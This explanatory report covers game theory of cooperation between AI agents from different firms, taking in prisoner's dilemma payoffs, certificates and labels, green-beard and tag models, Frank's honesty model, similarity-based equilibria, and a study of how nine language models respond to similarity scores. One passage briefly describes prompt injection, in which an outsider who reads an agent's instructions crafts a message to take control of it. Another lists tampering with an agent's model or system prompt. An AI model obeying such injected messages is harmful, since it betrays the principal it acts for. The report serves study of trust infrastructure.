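# Credentials, certification marks and reputation in cooperation between AI agents

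## Why an AI agent needs to know whom it is dealing with

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, and can deal with other such systems. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from text and can plan, write messages and operate software. As firms use agents to buy, sell and negotiate, agents from different firms deal with each other, and usually neither firm can see how the other's agent works. Credentials, certification marks and reputations are public evidence that a stranger can use to assess an agent without seeing how it works.

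The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which has a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a typical case. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier of a component. A supplier's agent replies that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The two firms have never traded, and the manufacturer's agent cannot check any of the three claims because the relevant records are confidential. The supplier, meanwhile, does not know whether the buyer is serious. Firms use human auditors in such cases today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

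*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits set in advance. In August 2026, humans still negotiated for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues treat having agents on both sides as a fairly near next step.

### The prisoner's dilemma

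Suppose the two firms have agreed on a deal. The supplier's agent can ship the grade of component it promised or a cheaper one. The manufacturer's agent can release the full payment or withhold part of it on a pretext. The goods ship before the payment clears, so each agent has to act without seeing what the other chose. An agent cooperates if it keeps the bargain and defects if it cheats. If both cooperate, each side gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the table, the manufacturer's payoff comes first.

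| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Manufacturer's agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier's agent cooperates, the manufacturer's agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the supplier's agent defects, the manufacturer's agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore better whatever the supplier's agent does. The supplier's agent faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and each side gets 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

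Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells, and say that defection "dominates" cooperation in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know its own payoffs but nothing about the other player.

Trusting the partner more doesn't help either. Let *p* be the probability that the manufacturer's agent assigns to the supplier's agent cooperating. Cooperating then brings the manufacturer's agent 2*p* on average, while defecting brings 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so an agent that cares only about the payoff from this one deal does better by defecting even when it is certain that its partner will cooperate. Good news about a partner can produce cooperation only if something links one side's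 behaviour to the other's, or to what happens afterwards.

Firms trade with strangers every day, mostly without cheating. A customer who gets the cheaper grade can go to court, place the next order elsewhere or warn other buyers. Each of these remedies reduces what a cheat can expect to gain, but only if someone can find or recognise the cheat again. None of them works when the partners meet only once and anonymously. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out cooperation between AI systems as a research field, gives the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let the others pass if they could commit to not taking the space.

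Agents make the problem worse in one respect. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has committed its firm to something or sent data to another firm, the firm cannot undo the step alone, and any dispute then runs at human or legal speed. Nobody can deter an agent by fining or dismissing it, so the penalty has to reach the principal.

A simple swap can have the same payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each own a cap and prefer the other's. If each trader's goods are worth 1 to itself and 2 to the other, each ends up with 2 if both hand over their goods and 1 if both keep them. If only one hands them over, that trader ends up with 0 and the other with 3. This is why the entry holds that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the prisoner's dilemma. Refusing to deal helps little, because it leaves a trader with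 its own goods, worth 1, the same as mutual defection.

The game also arises when nobody is trading. Suppose helping another agent lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The help might be a warning about a faulty part that took some work to find. If two agents decide at the same moment whether to help each other, each gets 2 − 1 = 1 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Adding 1 to every payoff does not change how they compare, and it gives 2, 1, 0 and 3 again.

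*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives the general rule for this "donation game". With a cost *c* to the helper and a benefit *b* to the partner, the four payoffs are *b* − *c*, 0, −*c* and *b*, which form a prisoner's dilemma whenever *b* > *c* > 0. Much of the theory of reputation uses this version, starting with work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1998. It suits the subject because help can go in only one direction, from an agent that has something to give to one that needs it.

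### Why agents cannot simply read each other

AI agents may be able to check a partner in a way people cannot, because one program can read another. Game theorists have worked out what programs could achieve if each saw the other's code before moving, which they call program equilibrium. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the thesis behind the funding programme to which CCTI belongs, lists "white-box access" among the advantages that AI agents might have over humans, meaning that one agent sees another's code and simulates how it would behave. With "black-box access", an agent sees only its partner's inputs and outputs. Direct inspection, in which an agent reads or runs its partner's code, weights or instructions before deciding how to treat it, requires white-box access, which is hard to get between firms. Reid and colleagues write that at a company's boundary, the other side's design, configuration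 and running state are ordinarily all hidden.

One reason is to protect trade secrets. The supplier's agent may have the lowest price the supplier will accept in its instructions, and a buyer who sees that price has no need to negotiate further. The company that trained the underlying model also needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. They were expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for it.

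Security is a second reason to refuse to disclose an agent's instructions. An outsider who can read them can look for gaps and write a message that exploits one to take control of the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that shows its instructions to honest partners also risks showing them to anyone who poses as one.

Even if both firms agreed to open everything, the manufacturer's agent would have billions of weights to inspect, and nobody knows how to tell from them whether the supplier's agent will ship the cheaper grade. It could run a copy and watch what it does, but it would learn less about situations it didn't test. Language models can respond differently to small changes in the wording of a request, and Reid and colleagues say that such unreliability remains scientifically difficult to characterise.

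The agent that a supplier demonstrates may also differ from the one that later negotiates. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed security design for agents that work across organisations, calls for a check on the model and prompt *actually running*, since behaviour depends on both. The threats it lists include someone replacing the model or tampering with the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an agent's output also depends on its adapter (a small add-on that specialises a model), the tools it calls and the other agents it works with, and different suppliers may provide each of these. A buyer who had read all of the supplier's own code could therefore still miss a component that changes how the agent behaves.

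Cryptography or special hardware may ease two of these obstacles, secrecy and later changes, because they are problems of access. Illegibility is a gap in scientific understanding and would remain even if every firm published everything.

### Evidence that can stand in for inspection

If an agent cannot inspect the inner workings of its partner, it has to rely on what the partner shows or what others report. The broadest term for this is a label, which is any public mark attached to an agent that others can base their behaviour on, whether or not the mark is true. A supplier's agent can label itself just by announcing "we deliver what we promise", which takes no effort. The kinds of evidence described below are meant to be more reliable than such an announcement.

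The most familiar evidence about an agent is its past conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and distinguishes it from trust, the private threshold that each partner sets for a given task. An agent with a good reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold a partner sets for a high-stakes task.

A certificate is a third party's statement that it has checked a claim. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that certificates could cover what data an agent collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy its principal has given it. A digital certificate can carry a signature that reveals any tampering.

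Evidence of identity links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. Chan and colleagues argue that strangers will deal more readily with such an agent because they have recourse if something goes wrong. They stress that the name need not be public as long as the right authority can obtain it. A more limited form of identification is already in commercial use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues date to January 2026 in Australia, lets a merchant recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

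Similarity labels show how alike two agents are. Two agents may be alike because they run on the same model, for example. An agent with this information might treat its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose.

Cryptographic proofs let a firm show that a statement is true without disclosing the records behind it. CCTI hypothesizes that agents with such proofs could reach agreements that humans, or agents without them, would not. A related technique, attestation, uses a key hidden in secure hardware to sign evidence of which program the hardware is running.

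*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a longer list by Hu and Rong, with six categories. Among them are "stake", money that an agent's backer forfeits if the agent behaves badly, and "constraint", a limit on what the agent is able to do. Both can support cooperation even when nobody knows anything about the partner, because stake changes the payoffs and constraint changes the available moves.

### Identity, competence and conduct

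According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, to trust people is to rely on them to be competent and willing to do something. Trust is usually a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. When the manufacturer's agent meets another agent over a network, it must first establish who that agent is, and then whether it is competent to do the task and willing to do it.

A manufacturer buying components through a supplier's agent needs to know about identity, competence and conduct. Identity concerns whether the agent really acts for the supplier it names. If the manufacturer can reliably confirm this, it knows whom to sue, but not whether the components are any good. Competence concerns whether the supplier can make the part to the required tolerance, and whether its agent can process an order without confusing the units. Conduct concerns whether the agent will ship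 the promised grade to this particular buyer even when shipping a cheaper grade would be more profitable. Only conduct is the choice between cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

An agent can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. A supplier with a verified name and excellent engineers may treat its large regular customers well and send the cheaper grade to a small firm that will never order again. Its certificates of identity and skill would still be accurate. Conduct varies with the partner far more than competence does, and a general mark of "trustworthiness" hides this difference.

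The reverse case also does damage. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent with honest instructions may deliver late because the two firms' systems attach different meanings to a field called "deadline". To the buyer, this looks like defection. They warn that agents dealing with strangers lose the ability to tell failed coordination from hostile behaviour, and a buyer's agent that punishes the mistake as fraud may end a relationship in which neither side had cheated.

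Existing work covers the three questions unevenly. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents from different builders, addresses whether an agent is the entity it claims to be, whether its advertised skills are genuine and whether others can later attribute its actions to it. It therefore covers identity and competence, but covers conduct only after the fact, through the record of who did what. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for agents that represent tenants and other parties in buildings, finds that research in its field examines whether an agent is compromised but neglects whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on.

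It is also easy to mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record of a hundred small orders, all delivered as agreed, would be genuine, but the manufacturer would learn very little from it about whether the supplier can make a difficult part.

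## What a label must say before it can support cooperation

Suppose a certifier knows for certain that a supplier's agent always cooperates, and issues a label that reads "this agent cooperates". The label is true and nobody can forge it. It still does not help the agent in a single meeting with a selfish partner, and it may do harm.

### Why "this agent cooperates" is the wrong label

A manufacturer's agent that cares only about its own payoff defects even when it is certain that its partner will cooperate, so the supplier's labelled agent gets 0. The manufacturer's agent would have defected on an unlabelled agent too, so the label changes nothing if the two have no choice of partner. If agents can choose whom to approach, the label makes things worse for the supplier's agent. A cheat can expect 1 from a partner that also defects and 3 from a labelled one, so it can use a public register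 of labelled agents to find partners to exploit.

The label helps with a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate. But the supplier's agent cooperates with everyone, so it has no defence against a selfish partner.

To cooperate, a selfish agent needs a reason to expect worse treatment if it is the kind of agent that defects. Both sides move at once, so the supplier's agent can't respond to its partner's move, only to something it sees beforehand, such as the partner's label.

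### A label with a condition

The useful label therefore certifies that its holder cooperates with other holders of the same label and defects against everyone else. Two holders who meet get 2 each, while a holder and a non-holder both defect and get 1 each. If only agents that follow this rule can hold the label, holding it is never worse than going without, and it is better as soon as one other agent holds it.

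The rule looks circular, since it describes holders by how they treat holders. The circle is harmless, because an agent only has to look for the mark on its partner and never has to work out what the partner would do. (Programs that condition on each other's code do have to deal with it.)

A label fails unless its holders defect on everyone else. If they cooperated with everyone, a non-holder could get 3 from each of them by defecting and would have no reason to join. In trade, defecting can simply mean declining to deal, which left both sides with 1 in the example of the two caps. The rule lowers payoffs when several labels compete. If half of all agents hold one label, half hold another and all are honest, each agent gets 2 from its own group and 1 from the other, an average of 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get under a single label.

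Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman give a much more general version of the result in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (2010). In their model, players can learn each other's strategy by communicating and base their own move on what they learn. If players can observe strategies with certainty, a game played only once can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma here, a player can always secure 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, qualifies.

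It is hard to make a label completely reliable. Suppose that some holders are frauds that defect on everyone, and that non-holders always defect. The table shows the row agent's payoff when it meets the column agent.

| | Honest holder | Fraud | Non-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest holder | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-holder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let *f* be the share of frauds among holders. When an honest holder meets another holder, it gets 2 with probability 1 − *f* and 0 with probability *f*, so it averages 2(1 − *f*). Without the label, it would get 1. A free label is therefore worth holding honestly only if 2(1 − *f*) exceeds 1, so *f* must be below one half. With 20% frauds, an honest holder averages 1.6. With 60%, it averages 0.8, and its principal would do better to give up the label and have the agent defect on everyone.

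A fraud that meets another holder gets 3 with probability 1 − *f* and 1 with probability *f*. Its average is 3(1 − *f*) + *f*, or 3 − 2*f*. Subtract the honest holder's 2 − 2*f* and exactly 1 is left, whatever the share of frauds. The reason is that cooperating, as in the donation game, costs an agent 1. Honest holders and frauds carry the same mark, so partners treat them alike, and the fraud keeps the 1 that the honest holder spends. (In other prisoner's dilemmas the gap can vary. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 2 − *f*.)

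A free label has no protection against fraud. Frauds earn 1 more than honest holders per meeting with another holder, at every value of *f*. If firms copy whatever earns most, *f* rises past one half and the label becomes worthless to honest holders. To prevent this, holding the label falsely must cost over 1 more per meeting than holding it honestly. A fee that both pay equally doesn't change the difference in earnings. If frauds bear the extra cost only once, it must be high, because an agent that meets 500 other holders under one label gains 500 by cheating them all.

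### Secret handshakes and their imitators

Evolutionary game theorists were studying conditional labels decades before AI agents could carry them. In their models, a label arises by mutation and spreads if its bearers do well. The equivalent for commercial agents is that a firm tries a new design and competitors copy it if it makes money.

The best-known version is the "secret handshake" of Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Robson imagines a population stuck in a poor outcome, and a few mutants that carry a signal that doesn't lower their payoff and look for it in each opponent. The mutants play like everyone else against ordinary opponents, so they lose nothing, and play for the better outcome with each other. In a population of defectors, where everyone gets 1 and two mutants who meet get 2 each, a mutant that meets its own kind with probability *m* averages 2*m* + (1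 − *m*) = 1 + *m*, so the mutants do better than the defectors however few they are.

An imitator can then send the same signal without cooperating, because sending it does not lower the sender's payoff. In each meeting between signallers, the imitator earns 1 more than the mutants it copies. Robson concludes that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a population can reach the better outcome temporarily but cannot stay there.

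The handshake works much better in other games. In a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the other, an agent that gives the signal and then doesn't match its partner hurts itself, so it has no motive to abuse the signal. In a prisoner's dilemma that the same partners play repeatedly, Robson's argument seems to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". The handshake is therefore weak in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where a cheat has nothing to lose afterwards.

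Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, examined what happens after the imitators take over. Everyone is then defecting again, but a new group can start cooperating with a different handshake, so the population cycles between defection and cooperation. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation prevails half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutation, it can last for long periods. Cooperation is generally more common when the payoff from mutual cooperation is much higher than from mutual defection and cheating a cooperator adds little, though Wiseman and Yilankaya also found cases where a bigger reward for cheating raised the level of cooperation.

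Like their handshake, the signals in a more recent simulation were costly to send. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) gave 1,800 simulated agents 100 possible signals with no fixed meaning. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals to answer with cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection stayed more common, and in most meetings one agent cooperated and the other defected. Whenever a signal won cooperation, exploiters began to send it too, so it lost its value and another signal replaced it. In a stag hunt, a coordination game in which nobody gains by cheating a cooperator, the same process produced almost complete cooperation.

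The signals in this simulation cost up to 0.5 to send, but each signal cost the same for every agent, so the cost did not reduce a cheat's advantage. How common a signal became depended less on its cost than on its net return, meaning the cooperation it currently brought in minus the cost. A buyer learns little from a label's high cost unless the label would have cost a cheat more.

### Green beards and tags

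Biologists met the same problem when they asked how altruism could evolve between unrelated animals. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) traces one explanation to William Hamilton, who in 1964 considered a "supergene" that would give its carrier a visible feature, let it perceive that feature in others, and make it respond to them. Richard Dawkins later imagined the feature as a green beard. A gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others with green beards is a biological form of conditional label. A "falsebeard" mutation keeps the beard but removes the helping behavior. Its carriers receive help without giving any, so biologists expect green-beard altruism to be short-lived.

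One well-known simulation seemed to show that cooperation could work with much less information. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) gave each of 100 agents a tag, a random number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent helped a partner only if the difference between their tags was no greater than its own tolerance. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents had no memory or reputation, and the same pair was unlikely to meet twice. After each generation, agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance with occasional mutations.

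Agents helped 73.6% of the time when they had three chances to help per generation, but 4.3% of the time when they had two. The rate also depended on the ratio of what the helper gave up to what the recipient gained. It was 24.7% at a ratio of 0.5, which this report's donation game uses, and 2.2% at 0.6.

Clusters of cooperating agents repeatedly replaced one another. A cluster with nearly the same tag would grow to 75–80% of the population, all helping each other. Then a mutant would appear whose tag was close enough to the cluster's to receive help, but whose tolerance was too small for it to help in return. Its descendants took over and became the next cluster, helping each other because they had inherited the same tag.

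Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, noticed that tolerance in the model could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always had to help each other. As clusters matured, up to 97% of agents carried the same tag, and most of the population had no way to defect. When Roberts and Sherratt changed only this rule, letting tolerance go slightly negative so that an agent could refuse everyone, the rate of helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

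The original model made fraud impossible, because an agent with the common tag could not refuse to help others that had it. Once agents could refuse, the tag no longer indicated how its bearer would behave.

In their reply, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod confirmed the result but attributed part of it to how mutation worked in the new version, which they thought produced too many agents that never help. They found that with less of this bias, similarity could still support cooperation, though how much depended on many settings. They agreed that cheats can invade any particular tag group, but thought what matters is how quickly a new group of more reliable cooperators replaces it. They also pointed out that some tags, such as an accent, are hard to copy. Hammond and Axelrod (2006) later conceded more in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, where they found that tags alone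 may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents start with a bias towards others like themselves.

The defence is weaker for AI agents than for animals. A text string such as "member of group X" is far easier to copy than an accent, and firms can deploy a new imitator much faster than a species can evolve one. Replacing the label each time someone abuses it would require every honest agent to learn the new one while keeping it from the cheats.

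### Trust in signs

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta described the problem from the point of view of someone deciding whether to trust a stranger. They used the term *krypta* for the hidden properties that matter to this decision, such as honesty or an interest in future business. They used *manifesta* for what can be observed, such as a face, a uniform or a seal on a letter. Relying on such signs replaces the problem of whether to trust the stranger with the problem of whether the signs are reliable. The danger is a mimic, who displays the sign of a hidden property without having the property.

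A mimic needs a label that people already trust, so honest holders that make a label more valuable also make it more worth faking. The manufacturer's agent therefore can't assume that a mark that was reliable last year is still reliable, and has to keep spending money to check it.

### Frank's model: paying to tell the honest from the cheats

The economist Robert Frank's theory of honesty, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), starts from the blush. Blushing gives away a lie, which is awkward at the time, but others can safely trust a person known to blush. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells an example from Frank's work in which two friends think of opening a restaurant. The one who cooks could overstate what the food cost, and the one who keeps the accounts could falsify them. Each could cheat undetected, so the business makes sense only if each can see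 that the other wouldn't.

If defectors were easy to recognise, they would die out. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* gives the example of defectors born with a letter D on the forehead. Only other defectors would deal with them, so they would get a payoff of 1 while cooperators got 2. If nobody could tell the two types apart, cooperators would die out, because they would earn 1 less than defectors in every meeting. Frank's model lies between these extremes, since cooperators can recognise each other, but only by giving up some of their payoff to look more closely.

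Reworking the model with the payoffs used here requires some assumptions. Let *q* be the share of cooperators and *k* the total payoff a cooperator gives up to find a partner by checking. Checks are always correct. A cooperator that checks can choose its partner and always finds another cooperator. A cooperator that doesn't check accepts any partner and cooperates. The type with the higher average payoff becomes more common, and agents adjust their checking faster than the mix of types changes.

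A cooperator that checks then earns 2 − *k*. One that doesn't check meets a cooperator with probability *q* and earns 2*q* on average. Checking is worth it if 2 − *k* is greater than 2*q*, that is, if *q* is below 1 − *k*/2.

When *q* is above that line, defectors are too rare for checking to be worthwhile, so nobody checks. Defectors then earn 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, while cooperators earn 2*q*, so the defectors' share grows. When *q* is below the line, all cooperators check and deal only with each other. They earn 2 − *k*, while defectors, who can deal only with other defectors, earn 1, so the cooperators' share grows as long as *k* is less than 1. The population therefore moves back towards 1 − *k*/2 from either side. If checking costs 0.2, about 90% of agents cooperate and 10% defect.

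The result changes if agents cannot choose their partners and a checker paired with a defector can only defect in return. The checker then gets 1 from that meeting and averages 2*q* + (1 − *q*) − *k*. Setting this equal to 2*q* gives *q* = 1 − *k*, so with the same *k* of 0.2, the share of cheats doubles to 20%. When all cooperators check, they earn 1 + *q* − *k* and defectors earn 1, so cooperation now spreads only if the share of cooperators is already above *k*. The same check therefore supports more cooperation in a marketplace that lets agents turn down a partner and look for another than in one that assigns partners.

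The temptation to cheat, the payoff of 3, appears in neither formula. If it rose to 4 in the version with assigned partners, 80% of agents would still cooperate, but the share of cooperators who check would have to rise from five-eighths to three-quarters to keep defectors' earnings equal to cooperators'. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), which models Gambetta's mimics and their targets, reaches the same conclusion. The amount of mimicry in equilibrium depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. With moderately accurate detection, there may be very little mimicry even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide.

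All this assumes that a closer look reveals the truth. Koliofotis points out that Frank's formal model allows only two of the four possible combinations of agent and marker: cooperators with the cooperators' marker and defectors with a different one. The model leaves out falsebeards, which are defectors with the cooperators' marker, and cooperation collapses if they are included.

Koliofotis defends the argument of Frank's 1988 book, *Passions within Reason*, that a single emotion such as sympathy causes both honest behaviour and the expression that others can see. If so, a mutation that removed the behaviour would have to act on the emotion, and would therefore remove the expression too. Whether human emotions work this way is an open empirical question. An AI agent's label and conduct usually have no such common cause. The label is in a separate file from the model and instructions that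 determine conduct, so a supplier can change what the agent does without changing its label.

Some experimental evidence also counts against Frank's theory. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that people in prisoner's dilemma experiments predicted their partners' choices better than chance, as the theory requires, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Evolution would therefore have favoured the selfish. In a reply with the same title, Frank (2005) accepted that his theory is related to the green-beard hypothesis but disputed that the experiments refute it.

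The payoffs used here show how both findings can be true. Suppose that checking is free, but cooperators judge a partner correctly only with probability *a*, and cooperate only when they judge the partner to be a cooperator. Two cooperators then average 1 + *a* each. Against a defector, a cooperator averages *a*, since it loses 1 with each mistake. A defector averages 3 − 2*a* against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. If half the population are cooperators, they average *a* + 0.5 and defectors average 2 − *a*, so cooperators do better only if they are right more than 75% of the time. If nearly everyone is a cooperator, the threshold is about 67%. If cooperators are very rare, they have to be right almost every time.

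## Labels that say how alike two agents are

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier have built their agents on the same language model and given them similar instructions. Neither agent knows whether the other is honest, but each has some reason to expect the other to decide as it does. A similarity label tells others how alike the agents are, either by naming a model or by giving a score out of 100. It doesn't show how either agent behaves, since two agents that always cheat are as alike as two that never do.

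### When an agent's own choice is evidence

The usual argument for defecting assumes that the partner is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent itself does, which may be false when the two agents are similar. Let *r* be the probability that the supplier's agent cooperates if the manufacturer's agent cooperates, and *s* the probability that it cooperates if the manufacturer's agent defects. Cooperating then brings the manufacturer's agent 2*r* on average, and defecting brings 3*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 2*s*. Cooperating is better if *r* − *s* is greater than one half. With an exact copy, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, so cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

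Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on picking it. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Neither agent can affect the other's move, so a causal reasoner treats *r* and *s* as equal and defects, even against an exact copy.

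Defenders of the causal view compare cooperating with a copy to getting up early when a gene causes both heart attacks and late rising. Getting up early would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but setting an alarm clock wouldn't reduce their risk of a heart attack. On this view, cooperating is likewise only evidence that the copy will cooperate, and it lowers an agent's payoff by 1. Defenders of the evidential view point out that two copies that reason their way get 2 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. A causal reasoner can accept this and reply that each cooperator would have got 3 if it alone had defected.

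People are rarely alike enough for the question to matter in practice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, argue that it matters for AI agents, many of which run on the same few models. They cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended towards the evidential view.

### One number instead of the source code

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the dispute by looking at the principals instead of the agents. Each principal gives its agent a policy before the game. The agents then see one number that measures how different the two policies are, and each policy determines what to do at each value of that number. The simplest useful policy is to cooperate if the difference is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise. A principal that changes its policy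 also changes the number the other agent sees, which affects how that agent behaves. Even a causal reasoner has to take this effect into account.

In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both firms set a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and get 2. If the manufacturer lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its agent sometimes cheats, the gap becomes 0.1, and its agent cooperates only when the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The supplier's agent still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates 90% of the time. On average, the manufacturer gains 0.2 by saving the cost of 1 in 20% of meetings, but loses 0.2 by missing the benefit of 2 in 10% of them, so it is no better off.

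Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The payoffs used here only just allow this. If mutual cooperation had a payoff of 3 and cheating a cooperator had a payoff of 4, the same change would leave the manufacturer 0.1 worse off.

The general result is much stronger. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every outcome that gives each side at least 1 is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, much as Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman found for players who observe each other's strategies. Full transparency, where each agent reads the other's code, supports the same set of outcomes. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both principals submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. The agreed policies keep the bargain when the value is 0 and punish when it is 1. This is close to a label whose holders cooperate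 only with each other.

The proof assumes that the number is truthful, that the principals may use threshold policies, and that somebody has picked a suitable measure. A number that never changes has no effect, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium whatever the measure. An odd measure can also support an unequal equilibrium in which the manufacturer's agent always cooperates and the supplier's agent defects a third of the time, for payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33 respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff if the measure treats both sides alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about a policy once the difference is large.

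The assumption that the number is truthful is the hard one to meet when the agents belong to different firms. The number has to describe how the two policies make the decision at hand, so someone has to compare policies that both firms keep secret. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a mediator, or agents that can see that the same code produced them both.

Agents may also fail to find the cooperative outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks against each other in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks with no earlier training generally ended in mutual defection. Another set first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. These networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but then unlearned some of that cooperation. Of 28 pairs,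 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

### The threshold of one half

Kundu and colleagues build evidential reasoning into the definition of an equilibrium. The similarity of two agents is a number *b* between 0 and 1. An agent that considers switching to another strategy assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability *b* and will otherwise keep its current strategy. If neither agent expects to gain from any switch, their shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0. When *b* is 1, both agents play whichever shared strategy has the highest payoff.

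Suppose both agents defect and get 1. An agent that switches to cooperating gets 2 if its partner follows and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 2*b*, so it gains by switching if *b* is above one half. If both cooperate, they get 2. An agent that switches to defecting then gets 1 if its partner follows and 3 if it doesn't, which averages 3 − 2*b*, so it gains only if *b* is below one half. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above one half, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below one half.

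The threshold equals what an agent gives up by cooperating, 1, divided by what its partner gains, 2. If the partner gained 5 instead, a similarity of one fifth would be enough. Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives has the same form, with relatedness in place of similarity.

In Kundu and colleagues' model, the similarity between two agents is fixed, whereas in the model of Oesterheld and colleagues it changes when a principal changes its policy. Defecting does not change a fixed score, so a causal reasoner will defect however high the score is. Kundu and colleagues accept this. They offer their equilibrium as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would behave that way.

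### What nine models did with a similarity score

To test the description, Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here and told each to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. The percentage ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

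| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | A random mix at every score, rising slowly |

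The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Most were cheaper models run with little reasoning effort, so stronger models may behave differently.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the exceptions. At a similarity score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that defecting is better whatever the partner does, and that both players would see this. At 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and so cooperated. At 100%, it made the same argument as GPT-5.4 mini. A perfect score can lead to either cooperation or defection, because knowing that two agents will make the same choice doesn't determine which one they will make.

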